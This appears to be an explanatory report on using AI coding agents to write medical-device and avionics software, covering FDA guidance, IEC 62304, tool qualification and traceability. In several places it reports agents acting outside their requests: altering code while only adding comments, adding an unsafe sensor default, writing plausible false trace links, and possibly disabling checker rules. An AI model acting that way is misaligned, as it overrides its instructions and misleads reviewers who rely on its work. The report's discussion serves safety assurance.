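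FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) mentions AI tools by name, but it covers software that a manufacturer uses to make devices or run its quality system, and it explicitly gives no recommendations on verifying the software in the device. For production and quality software, it advises manufacturers to match their checks to the harm a failure could cause. For example, if a system orders materials and delivers them to the production line, FDA does not consider the risk high as long as a qualified person checks the materials before use. If the system also automates that check, FDA considers the risk high because nobody would catch a mistake. EASA uses much the same reasoning about AI tools in aviation.

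Whether the guidance applies depends on what the coding agent does. If it writes a script for the calibration station in a pump factory, the script is production software and the guidance applies. If it writes the pump's firmware, the design controls apply instead, along with FDA's older guidance on software validation. An agent that keeps the firmware's design records or links tests to requirements is harder to classify. It automates part of the quality system, and ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate software used for that purpose, so the manufacturer would probably have to validate the agent. Biot-Med's *Vibe Coding in Medical Devices*, a guide from a company that sells software to device makers, recommends treating every AI coding assistant as a production or quality-system tool. This goes further than FDA's text, but it gives manufacturers a recognised method for deciding what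 the agent may do and how to check it.

### Can a manufacturer treat agent-written code as SOUP?

Most medical devices contain software whose history the manufacturer does not know, such as an operating system or an open-source library. IEC 62304 calls this SOUP (software of unknown provenance) and requires less work for it. The manufacturer must specify what the item has to do, record its version and supplier, review the published list of its known faults and manage the risk that it fails. The manufacturer does not have to produce a detailed design for the item or verify its units. If code from an agent counted as SOUP, a manufacturer could avoid much of the work that Class C requires.

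The standard's definition, quoted in full on a page from Atlassian, a maker of project management software, covers two kinds of item. One is existing, generally available software that was not developed for use in the device. The other is software "previously developed" without adequate records of its development.

The argument for treating agent-written code as SOUP relies on missing development records. Nobody can reconstruct how a language model arrived at a particular function, or which programs in its training data influenced it. The Atlassian page also interprets the definition of SOUP broadly, to cover any component that its makers did not develop under IEC 62304. On that interpretation, agent-written code looks much like a library downloaded from the internet.

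The argument against treating AI-written code as SOUP is stronger. The code is not generally available, and the agent wrote it specifically for the device. It is also not previously developed if the manufacturer commissioned it during the project. The records must cover the manufacturer's own development process, and the manufacturer can write the requirements, document the design, review the code and keep the test results. If missing records were enough, a company could let its own programmers skip their documentation and then call their code SOUP. The 2015 amendment states that a device's entire software system cannot be SOUP.

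A prototype is a less clear case. Suppose a cardiologist used an agent to write an analysis program two years before any company planned a product, and kept no records. The program is previously developed in the ordinary sense, and a manufacturer adding it to a larger system might reasonably classify it as SOUP. But the lighter duties would not help much, because the program lacks the supplier, public fault list and thousands of users that a popular library has. The manufacturer would have to find the faults itself, which would take much the same reviews and tests it was trying to avoid.

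Regulators and auditors may also be wary of such a shortcut because some manufacturers have misused a similar one. The standard has an easier route for legacy software, which is already on sale but lacks full evidence of compliance. Kaestner said in the Jama webinar that some manufacturers had used this route "to cheat", and the drafters plan to move it to an informative annex.

SOUP matters when an agent adds a third-party library. Biot-Med advises treating every package that an AI tool introduces as SOUP and monitoring it for security flaws. The manufacturer needs a way to detect these additions, since an agent can add a library with a single line of code.

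### Can a manufacturer get clearance for code that nobody has read?

Practitioners disagree about whether a manufacturer can get FDA clearance for "dark code", meaning code that no human has read. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) describes the prevailing view among regulatory consultants as a firm no, because they consider such code too opaque, too likely to contain unverified libraries and too detached from its requirements. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions and advertises guaranteed clearance for AI devices, disagrees. It argues that compliance depends on the evidence about the code, whoever wrote it.

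Innolitics would keep a prototype's core logic and build a "wrapper" around it. Its engineers would first write down what the algorithm must do and analyse the hazards. They would then add code that rejects bad inputs, handles crashes and checks that outputs fall within expected limits. Finally, they would list and assess the third-party libraries, test the whole system and link each requirement to a test. This would deal with many failures, but a range check only catches implausible answers. If an algorithm reports a healthy heart in a patient with early heart failure, the answer is within limits, so the wrapper passes it on.

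The firm also points to earlier changes that people expected FDA to resist. Manufacturers have since obtained clearance for devices built in short agile cycles, packaged in software containers or operated only from a command line. These examples show that FDA accepts new ways of organising and delivering software. They are weaker evidence about dark code, because none of these changes meant that no one had read the program.

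Innolitics cites no clearance whose public summary mentions AI-written code. It counts 963 AI-enabled products among 2,589 software devices cleared since 2016, but these are products that contain AI, which is separate from whether AI wrote their code. Some cleared devices may well contain code written by an agent. Innolitics notes that many manufacturers probably use agile methods without saying so in their public summaries, and the same could be true of coding agents.

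StarFish Medical's *What Is “Vibe Coding” and Should I Use It* is stricter. The company, which designs devices for clients, would discard any AI-written code that its developer does not understand, even if the code works. Its engineers once asked an AI tool to add comments to a program, which should not have changed what the program did. The tool also reactivated an old, disabled variable that hid another of the same name, and this set the result of a calculation to zero. StarFish otherwise treats AI-written code like any other software, and prefers to give AI tools small tasks whose results a developer can easily review.

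In practice the two firms are closer than they seem. Innolitics' rules for working with agents require someone to review and sign off on each change, even if it passes the tests. So even Innolitics, the main defender of dark code, does not appear to leave much of it in its products. The firms still disagree about how well the reviewer must understand the code. StarFish would not accept a reviewer who can compare a change with a list of acceptance criteria but cannot explain why the code works.

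IEC 62304 does not explicitly require a person to read the code. For a Class A program that displays appointment times, a manufacturer could probably rely on its requirements and system tests to comply. For Class C software, it would have to show that each unit follows a detailed design and handles faults correctly. Analysis tools and tests can provide part of that evidence, but a manufacturer probably could not make a convincing case today unless someone had read the code.

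### Example: an infusion pump's dose limit

Suppose a company is developing a pump that delivers a strong painkiller into a vein. A nurse enters the flow rate, and the software must refuse any rate above the drug's limit. An overdose could stop the patient's breathing, and nothing outside the software would prevent it, so the software is Class C. The company has an AI agent write the check. Biot-Med would advise against this, because its guide excludes medical calculations and safety algorithms from the work that AI assistants may do. IEC 62304 has no such exclusion.

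The limit is 10 milligrams per hour, but the agent's code compares 10 with the number the nurse enters, which is in millilitres per hour. For a solution of 1 milligram per millilitre, the rate is the same number in both units, so the check works. For a solution of 5 milligrams per millilitre, the code accepts 10 millilitres per hour and the patient receives 50 milligrams per hour, five times the limit. The tests will all pass if they use only the weaker solution.

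A reviewer would expect to find records like these:

| Record | What it should contain for the dose check |
|---|---|
| Risk management file | Overdose as a hazardous situation, the check as a risk control, and the reasons for Class C |
| Development plan | The agent and its version, the coding standard, and the verification tasks for the agent's output |
| Software requirements | The limit in milligrams per hour for every concentration, and what the pump does if the drug's data are missing |
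| Architecture | Where the check runs, and how the design stops other code from bypassing or altering it |
| Detailed design | The conversion from flow rate to dose, rounding, and the interface to the drug data |
| Defect analysis | Likely agent errors, such as confused units, and evidence that the team looked for them |
| Unit verification | Results of code review and tests against the acceptance criteria, including values at and just above the limit |
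| SOUP list | Any library the agent added, with its version and known faults |
| Integration and system tests | Expected and actual results, software version, equipment, date and the person responsible |
| Risk control trace | Links from the overdose hazard to the check, the ways it could fail, and the tests for each |
| Release record | Known remaining faults, their evaluation and the exact version released |

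Most of these records would be the same if an engineer had written the check. Whenever AI-written code affects safety, Biot-Med recommends also keeping the prompt, the model and its version, the reason a person accepted the result, and the reviewers' names. It recommends that two people sign off each risk control. If the saved prompt mentioned a limit of 10 without the unit, an investigator would see where the error came from. The prompt would not show that the code was right, though, because the agent could have made the same mistake after a perfect prompt.

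The order in which the company produces the records matters more. IEC 62304 allows work in any sequence, so the agent could write the code first and then derive the detailed design from it. The design would then describe comparing the entered rate with 10, just as the code does, and a reviewer checking one against the other would find nothing wrong. The reviewer would find the error only by comparing the design with a requirement that came from the hazard analysis and states the limit in milligrams. If the agent derived the requirement from the code as well, all the records could agree and the pump would still allow the overdose.

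## Can a coding agent be qualified as a development tool?

A company has to qualify a coding agent only if it relies on the agent's output without checking it. Under the present rules, no company could realistically qualify an agent to write high-level safety code that nobody reviews, because the required evidence is designed for tools that follow written rules. Qualifying an agent for a narrow checking job is more realistic, but still hard. Most companies would spend less by leaving the agent unqualified and qualifying the conventional tools that check its work.

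### When a tool needs qualification

Qualification under section 12.2 of DO-178C should show that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. Under an FAA order (2003) written for the previous edition, DO-178B, a team should qualify a tool if three conditions all hold: the tool can insert an error into the airborne software or miss an existing one, no other activity will verify its output, and the team uses that output to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives.

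Many powerful tools need no qualification. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the aviation standards, lists compilers among them, even though a compiler produces nearly all of the machine code that runs on the aircraft. Testers already check the compiler's output when they run the compiled program against its requirements.

For tools that do need it, DO-178C has three criteria, which depend on what the tool could do wrong and what the team claims on the strength of it:

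- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, and which could therefore insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that could fail to detect an error, where the team also uses the result to drop or reduce some other step.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could fail to detect an error, where the team claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

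Suppose a tool analyses the code and reports that the code can never divide by zero. If the team claims credit only for that analysis, criterion 3 applies. If the team also drops the tests that would have fed in a zero, criterion 2 applies. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several verification filters in series, and that using a criterion 2 tool removes one of them.

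The criterion and the software's DAL together give a tool qualification level, or TQL, from 1 (most demanding) to 5. Rapita Systems sets out the full scheme:

| | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion document, DO-330, sets the objectives for each level. The Forum counts 76 at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5, where most tools fall. At TQL-1, the tool's makers must specify, design, review and test it almost as if it were Level A flight software. At TQL-5, the user treats the tool as a black box and needs no record of how it was built. The FAA's order explains that the requirements differ because a code generator can introduce errors, while a checking tool can only miss errors that another process introduced.

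DO-330 dates from December 2011, and GlobalSpec's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* lists only a set of corrections since then, in February 2021. DO-330 was therefore not written with language models in mind.

### The schemes for cars and industrial systems

Under ISO 26262, a team rates a tool's impact and its error detection. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is the team's confidence that it would prevent or catch such a malfunction, rated TD1 for high, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything lower. These two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool is TCL1 if its error detection is TD1, TCL2 if it is TD2 and TCL3 if it is TD3.

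TCL1 tools are close to the least trusted, according to Validas, a German company that sells tool qualification, because the team has to catch their mistakes by other means. They need no qualification, but if catching those mistakes takes manual code review, a TCL1 tool may cost more to use than a qualified one. The integrity level matters only after the tool has been classified, when the developer chooses how to qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, the standard most strongly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard. At ASIL A, it more strongly recommends relying on past use and on an assessment of how the supplier built the tool.

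IEC 61508 classifies tools by how they can affect the executable program. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces something that contributes to the program. For T2 and T3 tools, the developer assesses how far the project relies on the tool and how it might fail. For a T3 tool, the developer also needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or manual, from validation, a history of successful use, or both. Without that evidence, the developer must have effective measures to control failures that faults in the tool could cause.

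### One agent in three jobs

Under all of these schemes, a tool's grade depends on how it is used. The same agent, running the same model, can need no qualification for one use and the most demanding kind for another.

| Job | DO-178C and DO-330 | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts code that others fully verify | No qualification | TI2, TD1: TCL1 | T3, with little reliance on the agent |
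| Generates code whose review the team skips | Criterion 1: TQL-1 at DAL A, TQL-2 at B, TQL-3 at C | TI2, usually TD3: TCL3 | T3, with heavy reliance on the agent |
| Checks code that others wrote | Criterion 3: TQL-5; criterion 2 if the team drops another step | TI2, TD2 or TD3: TCL2 or TCL3 | T2 |

The schemes differ on agents that draft code. Fully verifying the code removes the need to qualify the agent in aviation and lowers it to TCL1 in cars, but does not change its class under IEC 61508, because the code still ends up in the executable program. A developer would therefore keep the agent in class T3 and argue that later reviews and tests control its failures. It is unclear how much more an assessor would want. Slotosch, the founder of Validas, says in the talk *Using AI Agents in Contract-Based Design* that the car rules already cover agents used as development tools.

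An agent that can only check code falls under criterion 3, which carries the lightest qualification grade in aviation. The FAA's order describes a tool that adds measuring instructions to the code for a test and removes them afterwards. If nobody verifies the code after the removal, the tool may have changed the product, so it counts as a development tool even though the team uses it for testing. An agent that reviews code and fixes the problems it finds is in the same position. To keep it under criterion 3, the team would have to remove its write access.

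### How a conventional code generator qualifies

SCADE Suite, a modelling tool sold by Ansys, shows what TQL-1 requires. Airbus has used it for flight control software. An engineer draws the control logic as a diagram in a formally defined language, so each diagram has exactly one meaning. The code generator, KCG, turns the diagram into C by fixed rules. For example, a block that holds a signal between two limits always becomes the same pattern of comparisons and assignments.

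The argument for qualifying a code generator relies on its fixed rules. As Pothon describes it, the generator's requirements define every rule for turning input into source code, reviewers check that each rule is correct, and testers check that the generator implements it. Because a finite set of rules covers an unlimited number of possible diagrams, tests on well-chosen diagrams also provide evidence about how the generator will handle untested ones.

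With that evidence, a team can skip most of its review of the generated source code. It still has to verify the diagram, because a generator translates a wrong diagram into wrong code. It also has to show that the generator ran on every input file, and then analyse the worst-case running time and memory use. DO-330 describes three ways to test the program against its low-level requirements, which here are the diagrams. The team can base the tests on the diagrams themselves, base them on the requirements from which engineers drew the diagrams, or rely on the qualification together with a representative set of input files.

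An applicant qualifies a tool for one specific system, so a generator's approval for one aircraft does not extend to the next. The supplier can still package the evidence so that later projects reuse most of it.

Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria developed CompCert, a C compiler, and proved a theorem about it, using a computer to check the proof. Roughly, if the source program has a defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the resulting assembly code does only what the source program allows. The theorem covers every program that the compiler accepts, not just those that somebody has tested. It doesn't show that the source program is what the aircraft needs, and it depends on the formal definitions of C and of the processor being right.

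Reviewers can't check a coding agent's translation rules one by one, because the rules are not written down anywhere. Nobody can state a theorem like CompCert's for a coding agent, because a requirement in ordinary English has no formal meaning that the code could be proved to preserve.

### The obstacles, one at a time

Some common objections to qualifying a language model are weaker than they seem. Others rule out qualification at TQL-1 but do not apply at TQL-5.

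Operational requirements state what the user needs the tool to do. RTCA (2020) explains that a user may write the final version long after the tool was built, since these requirements serve to validate the tool rather than to develop it. The fact that no supplier trained a language model to meet an avionics company's list therefore does not by itself rule out qualification. Starting at TQL-4, however, the tool's own requirements must describe all its functions, and a general coding agent has no complete list of functions. If the company tries to qualify only one function, DO-330 requires protection that prevents the unqualified functions from affecting it. In a language model every function runs on the same weights, and nobody knows how to separate them in that way.

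At the higher qualification levels, the supplier must show how it designed and checked the tool. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, found this a serious problem even for ordinary commercial tools, whose makers rarely disclose their translation algorithms. He thought attempts at qualification were "most likely doomed" unless a company built the tool itself or the maker disclosed the design. Even if the supplier of a coding agent handed over the language model's training data and training program, a reviewer could not trace the agent's handling of a particular requirement to a decision that somebody made. Measuring structural coverage would not help either, because the program that runs a neural network performs much the same arithmetic for every input. A few prompts could exercise nearly all its lines and reveal almost nothing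 about the weights.

A qualification applies to one version of the tool. If the supplier changes the model, the company using it must analyse the change and repeat any verification the change affects, which it can't do if the supplier changes the model without announcing it. A company can avoid this problem by running a model with published weights on its own computers and keeping that version for as long as it likes, though it will fall behind the best commercial models.

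An agent has no finite list of rules to test, so testers can only sample its output. Suppose a Level A program has 10,000 functions and the company wants to expect no more than one wrong function among them, though even one may well be unacceptable. The agent's error rate must then be at most one in 10,000. If errors occur independently, the agent would have to write about 30,000 functions without an error to show this with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free test hours. With one error in the sample, it would take about 47,000. The sampled tasks would also have to resemble the project's tasks.

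Someone must also judge whether each of those 30,000 functions is correct. If engineers do it, they will review three times as much code as they would by reviewing the project's code directly. If the company has an automatic method reliable enough to do it, it could apply that method to the project's code and leave the agent unqualified. Kornecki argued in 2007 that nobody has a reason to put a large effort into qualifying a conventional generator when a much smaller effort to verify its output achieves the same thing. Qualifying a conventional generator can still be worthwhile because its makers test the rules once and many projects benefit, but an agent's test results carry over much less well.

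### Would repeatable output solve the problem?

Practitioners often argue more simply that a language model can't qualify because it isn't deterministic. DO-178B did allow only deterministic tools to qualify, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Kornecki noted that this definition doesn't depend on how the tool produces the output, so it does not require proof of the tool's internal behaviour.

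Under its order, the FAA interpreted the rule more loosely for some tools, which could count as deterministic if the applicant could show that every possible variation in their output was correct. Tools that affect the final executable program still had to meet the strict version. The FAA later deleted the chapter on tools from the order, and DO-178C appears to have dropped the rule, since Pothon's guide to the new scheme does not list determinism among the conditions. Many people in the field still treat it as in force. In June 2026, Olivier Charrier of Wind River, a maker of operating systems for aircraft, told an ELISA workshop that probabilistic results do not fit qualification and that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes. ELISA's recap of the workshop adds that teams should not claim credit for AI output until then.

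A company could try to satisfy the old rule by freezing the model's weights and fixing the random seed, the number that determines how the model chooses among likely next words. This does not always work. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, point out that model services can return different results even under settings meant to keep results the same, because of small numerical effects and the grouping of many users' requests into changing batches. A company that controls its own hardware can remove much of this variation.

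Even if a fixed seed removes all variation between runs, the agent can still misread a requirement. For example, a requirement might call for an alarm if oil pressure stays below a limit for five seconds, and the agent might write code that adds up all the seconds below the limit since take-off. With a fixed seed, it will write the same wrong code every time. Rewording the requirement slightly might produce the right code or a different mistake, so a successful test on one wording is little evidence that the agent will handle another correctly. By contrast, a generator that numbered its variables differently on each run would break the old rule that the same input must produce the same output, but the differences would be harmless.

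To qualify a tool, the tests must predict how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Repeatability helps because an investigator can reproduce a failure and a tester can rerun a case, but it isn't enough to make the tests predictive. A revised standard that only restated the determinism rule would keep out some harmless tools and might let in a frozen model that is consistently wrong.

### Could an agent qualify as a checker?

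TQL-5 avoids most of these obstacles. The user has to show only that the tool meets its operational requirements in normal use, and needs no design data, training history or structural coverage. A company could define a narrow job, such as reporting every array access without a bounds check in a C file, and test an agent on it.

That requirement is difficult to word. If the agent must find every violation of the coding standard, one miss in the tests shows that it does not comply. If it must find at least 95%, it may comply, but DO-330 also requires the user to check that the requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed. Finding 95% of the violations does not establish that the source code conforms to the coding standard, which is the DO-178C objective. At every tool qualification level, including TQL-5, the user must also analyse the tool's known problems, but no language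 model supplier has a list of known problems in the sense that a compiler maker does.

A decent argument for qualifying an agent is that human reviewers miss violations too, and qualification only has to give confidence equivalent to the process that the tool replaces. Pothon describes the drafters as wanting to encourage tools that are at least as dependable as manual work. If an agent found more violations than trained reviewers in a fair trial, refusing it credit would look odd. That comparison needs an accepted figure for how well human reviewers do, which DO-178C does not provide. An applicant would have to agree on one with the authority and show that the agent's misses were no more dangerous than a person's.

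A safer arrangement is to add the agent to the existing checks and claim no credit for it. At the ELISA workshop, Nicola Di Miscio advised tuning AI reviewers to miss as little as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. An unqualified agent used this way can only add to what the qualified tools and engineers find, provided the engineers don't become less careful because of it.

### Qualifying the checkers instead

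The main alternative to qualifying the agent is to leave it out of the safety argument. The agent can write any code in a separate workspace, but that code enters the project only after passing checks the agent cannot influence. Mandl and colleagues call this arrangement a deterministic envelope. Before the agent starts, the team decides which properties of the result matter and what they must be, and records the prompt, model version and settings. Two results count as equivalent if they match on those properties, which for a coding agent might be the tested behaviour, the interfaces, any new libraries and the files changed. The rule for accepting code stays the same even if different runs produce different code.

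A fixed exit check is only as good as π, the list of properties it checks. If the team leaves running time out of π, two versions of a function count as equivalent even if one takes ten times as long, and the slow one may miss a deadline in flight.

DO-330 has guidance on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Pothon lists four considerations, and all of them apply to an agent:

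- The checker must cover the verification objectives for which the team claims credit. A coding-standard checker does not show that the code meets its requirements.
- The team must set it up as its qualification assumed. An agent that can edit the configuration file could switch off the rule its code breaks.
- One mistake should not affect both tools, as it might if they share a library or if the same agent wrote the checker's rules.
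- The unqualified tool must not interfere with the checker while it runs, so the team should run the checker on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

How much does this save? DO-178C has six objectives for the source code itself, apart from those on the compiled program and its data files. A qualified generator can earn credit for all six, within the limits described earlier. With an unqualified agent, qualified checkers take over only part of the work:

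| Objective for the source code | Qualified code generator | Unqualified agent with qualified checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the low-level requirements | Qualification covers it | Engineers review the code, or prove it where the requirements are formal |
| Complies with the architecture | Qualification covers it | Tools can map calls and data flows; engineers judge them |
| Is possible to verify | Qualification covers it | Tools flag some awkward structures; engineers judge the rest |
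| Conforms to the coding standard | Qualification covers it | A checker covers the rules that a tool can decide |
| Traces to the low-level requirements | Qualification covers it, if every input file went through | Tools find missing links; engineers judge whether the links are right |
| Is accurate and consistent | Qualification covers it, except for timing and memory use | Analysis tools find errors such as overflow; engineers do the rest |

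The company avoids the 76 objectives of TQL-1, which it probably could not have met anyway. Three checkers under criterion 3 would have to meet 14 objectives each, or 42 in all, and many vendors sell kits with much of the evidence ready. The company can also switch to a better model at any time, because no qualification depends on the agent.

Most of the remaining cost is labor. At Levels A to C, engineers still have to compare the code with its requirements. If writing code takes a fifth of a project's hours, an agent that writes it instantly saves at most that fifth, and less if its code is harder to review than a colleague's. Teams that already have good automatic checks gain the most. A team that has relied on careful programmers and few tools will have to buy checking tools before it saves anything.

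Some companies may hope to reduce the cost of qualification by having a second, different model check the first. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative to ordinary qualification, but Pothon notes in a separate paper that it does not define the effect of using them and that authorities may reach different conclusions. It is also doubtful that two language models trained on much the same public code would count as dissimilar.

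A more promising approach is to have the agent write a conventional code generator or checker, which the company could then verify and qualify in the normal way. The finished tool has fixed rules that people can read, review and test, and it runs without the agent. Any errors the agent made are ordinary bugs in the tool. The company pays for the verification once and can reuse much of the evidence on later projects, so this approach suits repetitive code, such as data conversions, better than one-off control logic.

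### The draft annex on AI tools

A standard written for AI tools may eventually change some of these answers. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification meant to follow the technical report TR 5469, has three parts: requirements, guidance and worked examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the first part from the German standards body DIN, that part covers the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, and developers are to use it together with the existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety.

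Validas' *Oscar Slotosch Leads Germany’s Delegation for AI Tool Qualification* (2025), written before a June 2025 meeting of the working group, reported no consensus on whether other standards should refer to Appendix C, the draft's annex on AI tools, or the group should revise it. The decision matters to toolmakers because a supplier can prepare one body of evidence if the standards for cars and industrial systems all cite the appendix, but will have to prepare several if each field sets its own requirements.

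In June 2026, ISO listed all three parts as committee drafts whose comment periods had closed. ISO/IEC gives 11 April 2026 as the closing date for the part with worked examples. The drafts must pass another ballot before publication, and their contents could change. The published parts would not bind aviation, because DO-178C refers to DO-330 for tools, and no revision of DO-330 for AI has appeared.

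## Can agent-written code be traced to its requirements?

If a company does not qualify its coding agent, engineers must judge whether the agent's code traces to the requirements. An agent can write a full set of trace links in minutes, and a script can confirm that none is missing. But some of the links may be false, and a complete set can hide behaviour that the agent added without a requirement.

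### What a trace link is for

A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the function that implements it. Engineers follow links forwards, from requirements to code and tests, to check whether they have built and tested everything they were asked for. They follow links backwards to check whether every piece of code has a reason to exist. Links also help with maintenance, because engineers can use them to find the code that has to change when a requirement changes (Hey and Frattini, 2026, *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*). NASA's software engineering handbook describes testers tracing a failed test back to its requirement and discovering that the requirement was unclear.

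DO-178C requires links in both directions along the chain from requirements to code. Suppose an aircraft needs a warning about its cabin altitude, the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure as the cabin air. Airliners normally keep cabin altitude at or below 8,000 feet.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft warns the crew of an unsafe cabin altitude |
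| High-level requirement | The software turns on the warning when cabin altitude is above 10,000 feet |
| Low-level requirement (LLR-27) | Set `warning_on` to true when the altitude from the cabin pressure sensor is above 10,000 feet, and otherwise to false |
| Source code | The function `update_cabin_warning` |
| Test case | Inputs of 9,000 and 11,000 feet, with the warning expected off and then on |
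| Test result | Pass, with the software version and date |

Trace links are part of the safety evidence. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. In that argument, the claim that the finished program meets its high-level requirements rests on the test cases and procedures, the test results, and the trace data. If a link is false, a passing test may support a different requirement from the one it seems to support.

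The chain is shorter at Level D. *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, a set of slides on the standard's records, marks source code as not required at that level. The team must link its high-level requirements to the system requirements and to the tests, but it doesn't have to link the code to anything. Unrequested behaviour in an agent's Level D code could therefore easily go unnoticed.

Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that, at Level A, code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. The safety engineers assessed only the functions they knew about, so an extra one could interact with the rest of the aircraft in ways that nobody considered.

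### Derived requirements

Design work always adds details. For example, the system requirement for the cabin warning does not specify how often to read the sensor, so someone on the software team has to decide. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement. According to the FAA's comparison of the two editions, DO-178C made the definition more precise by including functionality that goes beyond what the higher-level requirement specifies. Holloway (2015), in an earlier paper also called *Explicate '78*, observed that many people take the term to mean a requirement derived from a higher-level one, which is nearly the opposite of what it means.

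Holloway and Graydon show that DO-178C's argument depends heavily on the software team sending derived requirements back to the safety engineers, a duty that applies even at Level D. The standard contains no safety analysis of its own, so its argument works only if the requirements the team adds reach a separate safety process.

Suppose an agent receives LLR-27 and writes this function:

```c
/* Implements LLR-27 */
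void update_cabin_warning(void)
{
    float altitude = 8000.0f;
    if (sensor_valid()) {
        altitude = read_cabin_altitude();
    }
    warning_on = (altitude > 10000.0f);
}
```

The function meets LLR-27 when the sensor works. Both tests pass, and the comment at the top links the function to the requirement. But the agent also chose to have the software assume 8,000 feet when the sensor fails, which keeps the warning off. If the cabin then loses pressure, the crew gets no warning from this function.

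The agent should have stopped or proposed a derived requirement, such as "If the cabin pressure sensor's data are invalid, use a cabin altitude of 8,000 feet." A safety engineer would probably reject that requirement and ask for a fault message to the crew instead. In the code, the default value looks like ordinary careful programming, since many programs use defaults to avoid crashing. A tester might think to try an invalid sensor reading, but LLR-27 doesn't specify the expected result. Structural coverage analysis, covered in the next section, is another way to find such code.

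### What changes when an agent writes the links

Human programmers also add undocumented defaults, and their teams often write trace links late. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva, 2025) reports that aerospace companies mostly assemble their trace records by hand at the end of a project, in large spreadsheets with inputs from several tools.

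That work is tedious, but it forces someone to check which requirement each function serves. An engineer who can't find one has discovered a problem, whereas an agent with the same task will usually find a plausible candidate. For instance, it could link the 8,000-foot default to LLR-27 because both concern cabin altitude. The link would rationalise the code after the fact, and the record would no longer show the gap that an engineer might have noticed.

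Coding agents sometimes make changes that nobody asked for, which *Wink* (2026), a study of hundreds of coding-agent runs, lists as a kind of misbehaviour. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 paired scenarios. The agent acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't end with a statement of what was in and out of scope, and in none when it did. This suggests that explicit limits work well, although the pilot tested one agent with one model, and a real project can't list every possible addition in advance.

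Abdo and Brom's own study covered nine pieces of work in seven projects, five of which produced books or research papers rather than software. Each task named the files that the agent could change. After each block of tasks, a second agent compared the project folder with an earlier inventory, and it recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Most came from the researchers' own requests during the work or from the computing environment, and only one undeclared change in the folder came from the agent doing the tasks. That is a good result, but the check only identifies which files changed. It would miss the cabin warning's default value because the agent had permission to edit that file.

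Agents also leave out requirements. *TraceDev* (2026) describes code that a multi-agent system generated from a use case for a tourism application. The code followed the main sequence of events but did not cover all the requirements. *RepoTrace* (2026) finds that omissions are a greater risk in long sessions, when an agent may focus on the latest request and lose earlier ones. Both papers propose keeping the links between requirements and code up to date during development. In RepoTrace, people and agents can both edit the map of these links.

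For safety-critical code, it seems better to approve the low-level requirements before the agent sees them, so that the code cannot influence their wording. The team can also tell the agent to list every assumption it makes, then treat each one as a possible derived requirement. Similarly, the agent in Abdo and Brom's workflow must record problems outside its task without fixing them. However, the list will omit any assumption the agent doesn't notice it has made. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) notes that the ability to detect missing information varies with the model, the prompt and the agent's configuration.

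### Must a company keep its prompts and logs?

DO-178C, published in 2011, lists 22 kinds of record, but prompts and agents' plans and logs are not among them. Whether a company must keep them depends on how it uses them. If engineers fully review and test the agent's code, a prompt is much like a conversation between two colleagues, which the standard does not require them to record.

A prompt becomes a formal record if it contains a requirement that the team hasn't written down elsewhere. For example, an engineer might tell the agent during a session to ignore sensor readings that last less than a second. That instruction changes what the aircraft does, so the team must move it into the requirements, where others can review it. A file of instructions that the agent reads at the start of every session is more like a tool setting, and the team should keep it under version control with the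 rest of the development environment.

Teams should be more cautious with logs. If they cite a log as proof that a test passed, the entry should come from the test tool, not from the agent's description of what it did. Abdo and Brom treat an agent's report of its changes as a claim rather than evidence. Logs are also easily lost. Their seven projects ran for less than two months, yet transcripts of the main agent's sessions survived for only three, and one of those sets was incomplete.

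A better reason to record which items an agent produced comes from *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), slides from a company that sells assurance tools. It argues that a team without such records cannot tell AI-written items from human-written ones. The team then can't show that people checked everything an unqualified tool produced, which is the condition for leaving the tool unqualified. The minimum record is therefore the item, the fact that an agent wrote it, and its review status. Full transcripts are useful for investigating a fault but harder to justify as a requirement.

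### Can a prompt be a low-level requirement?

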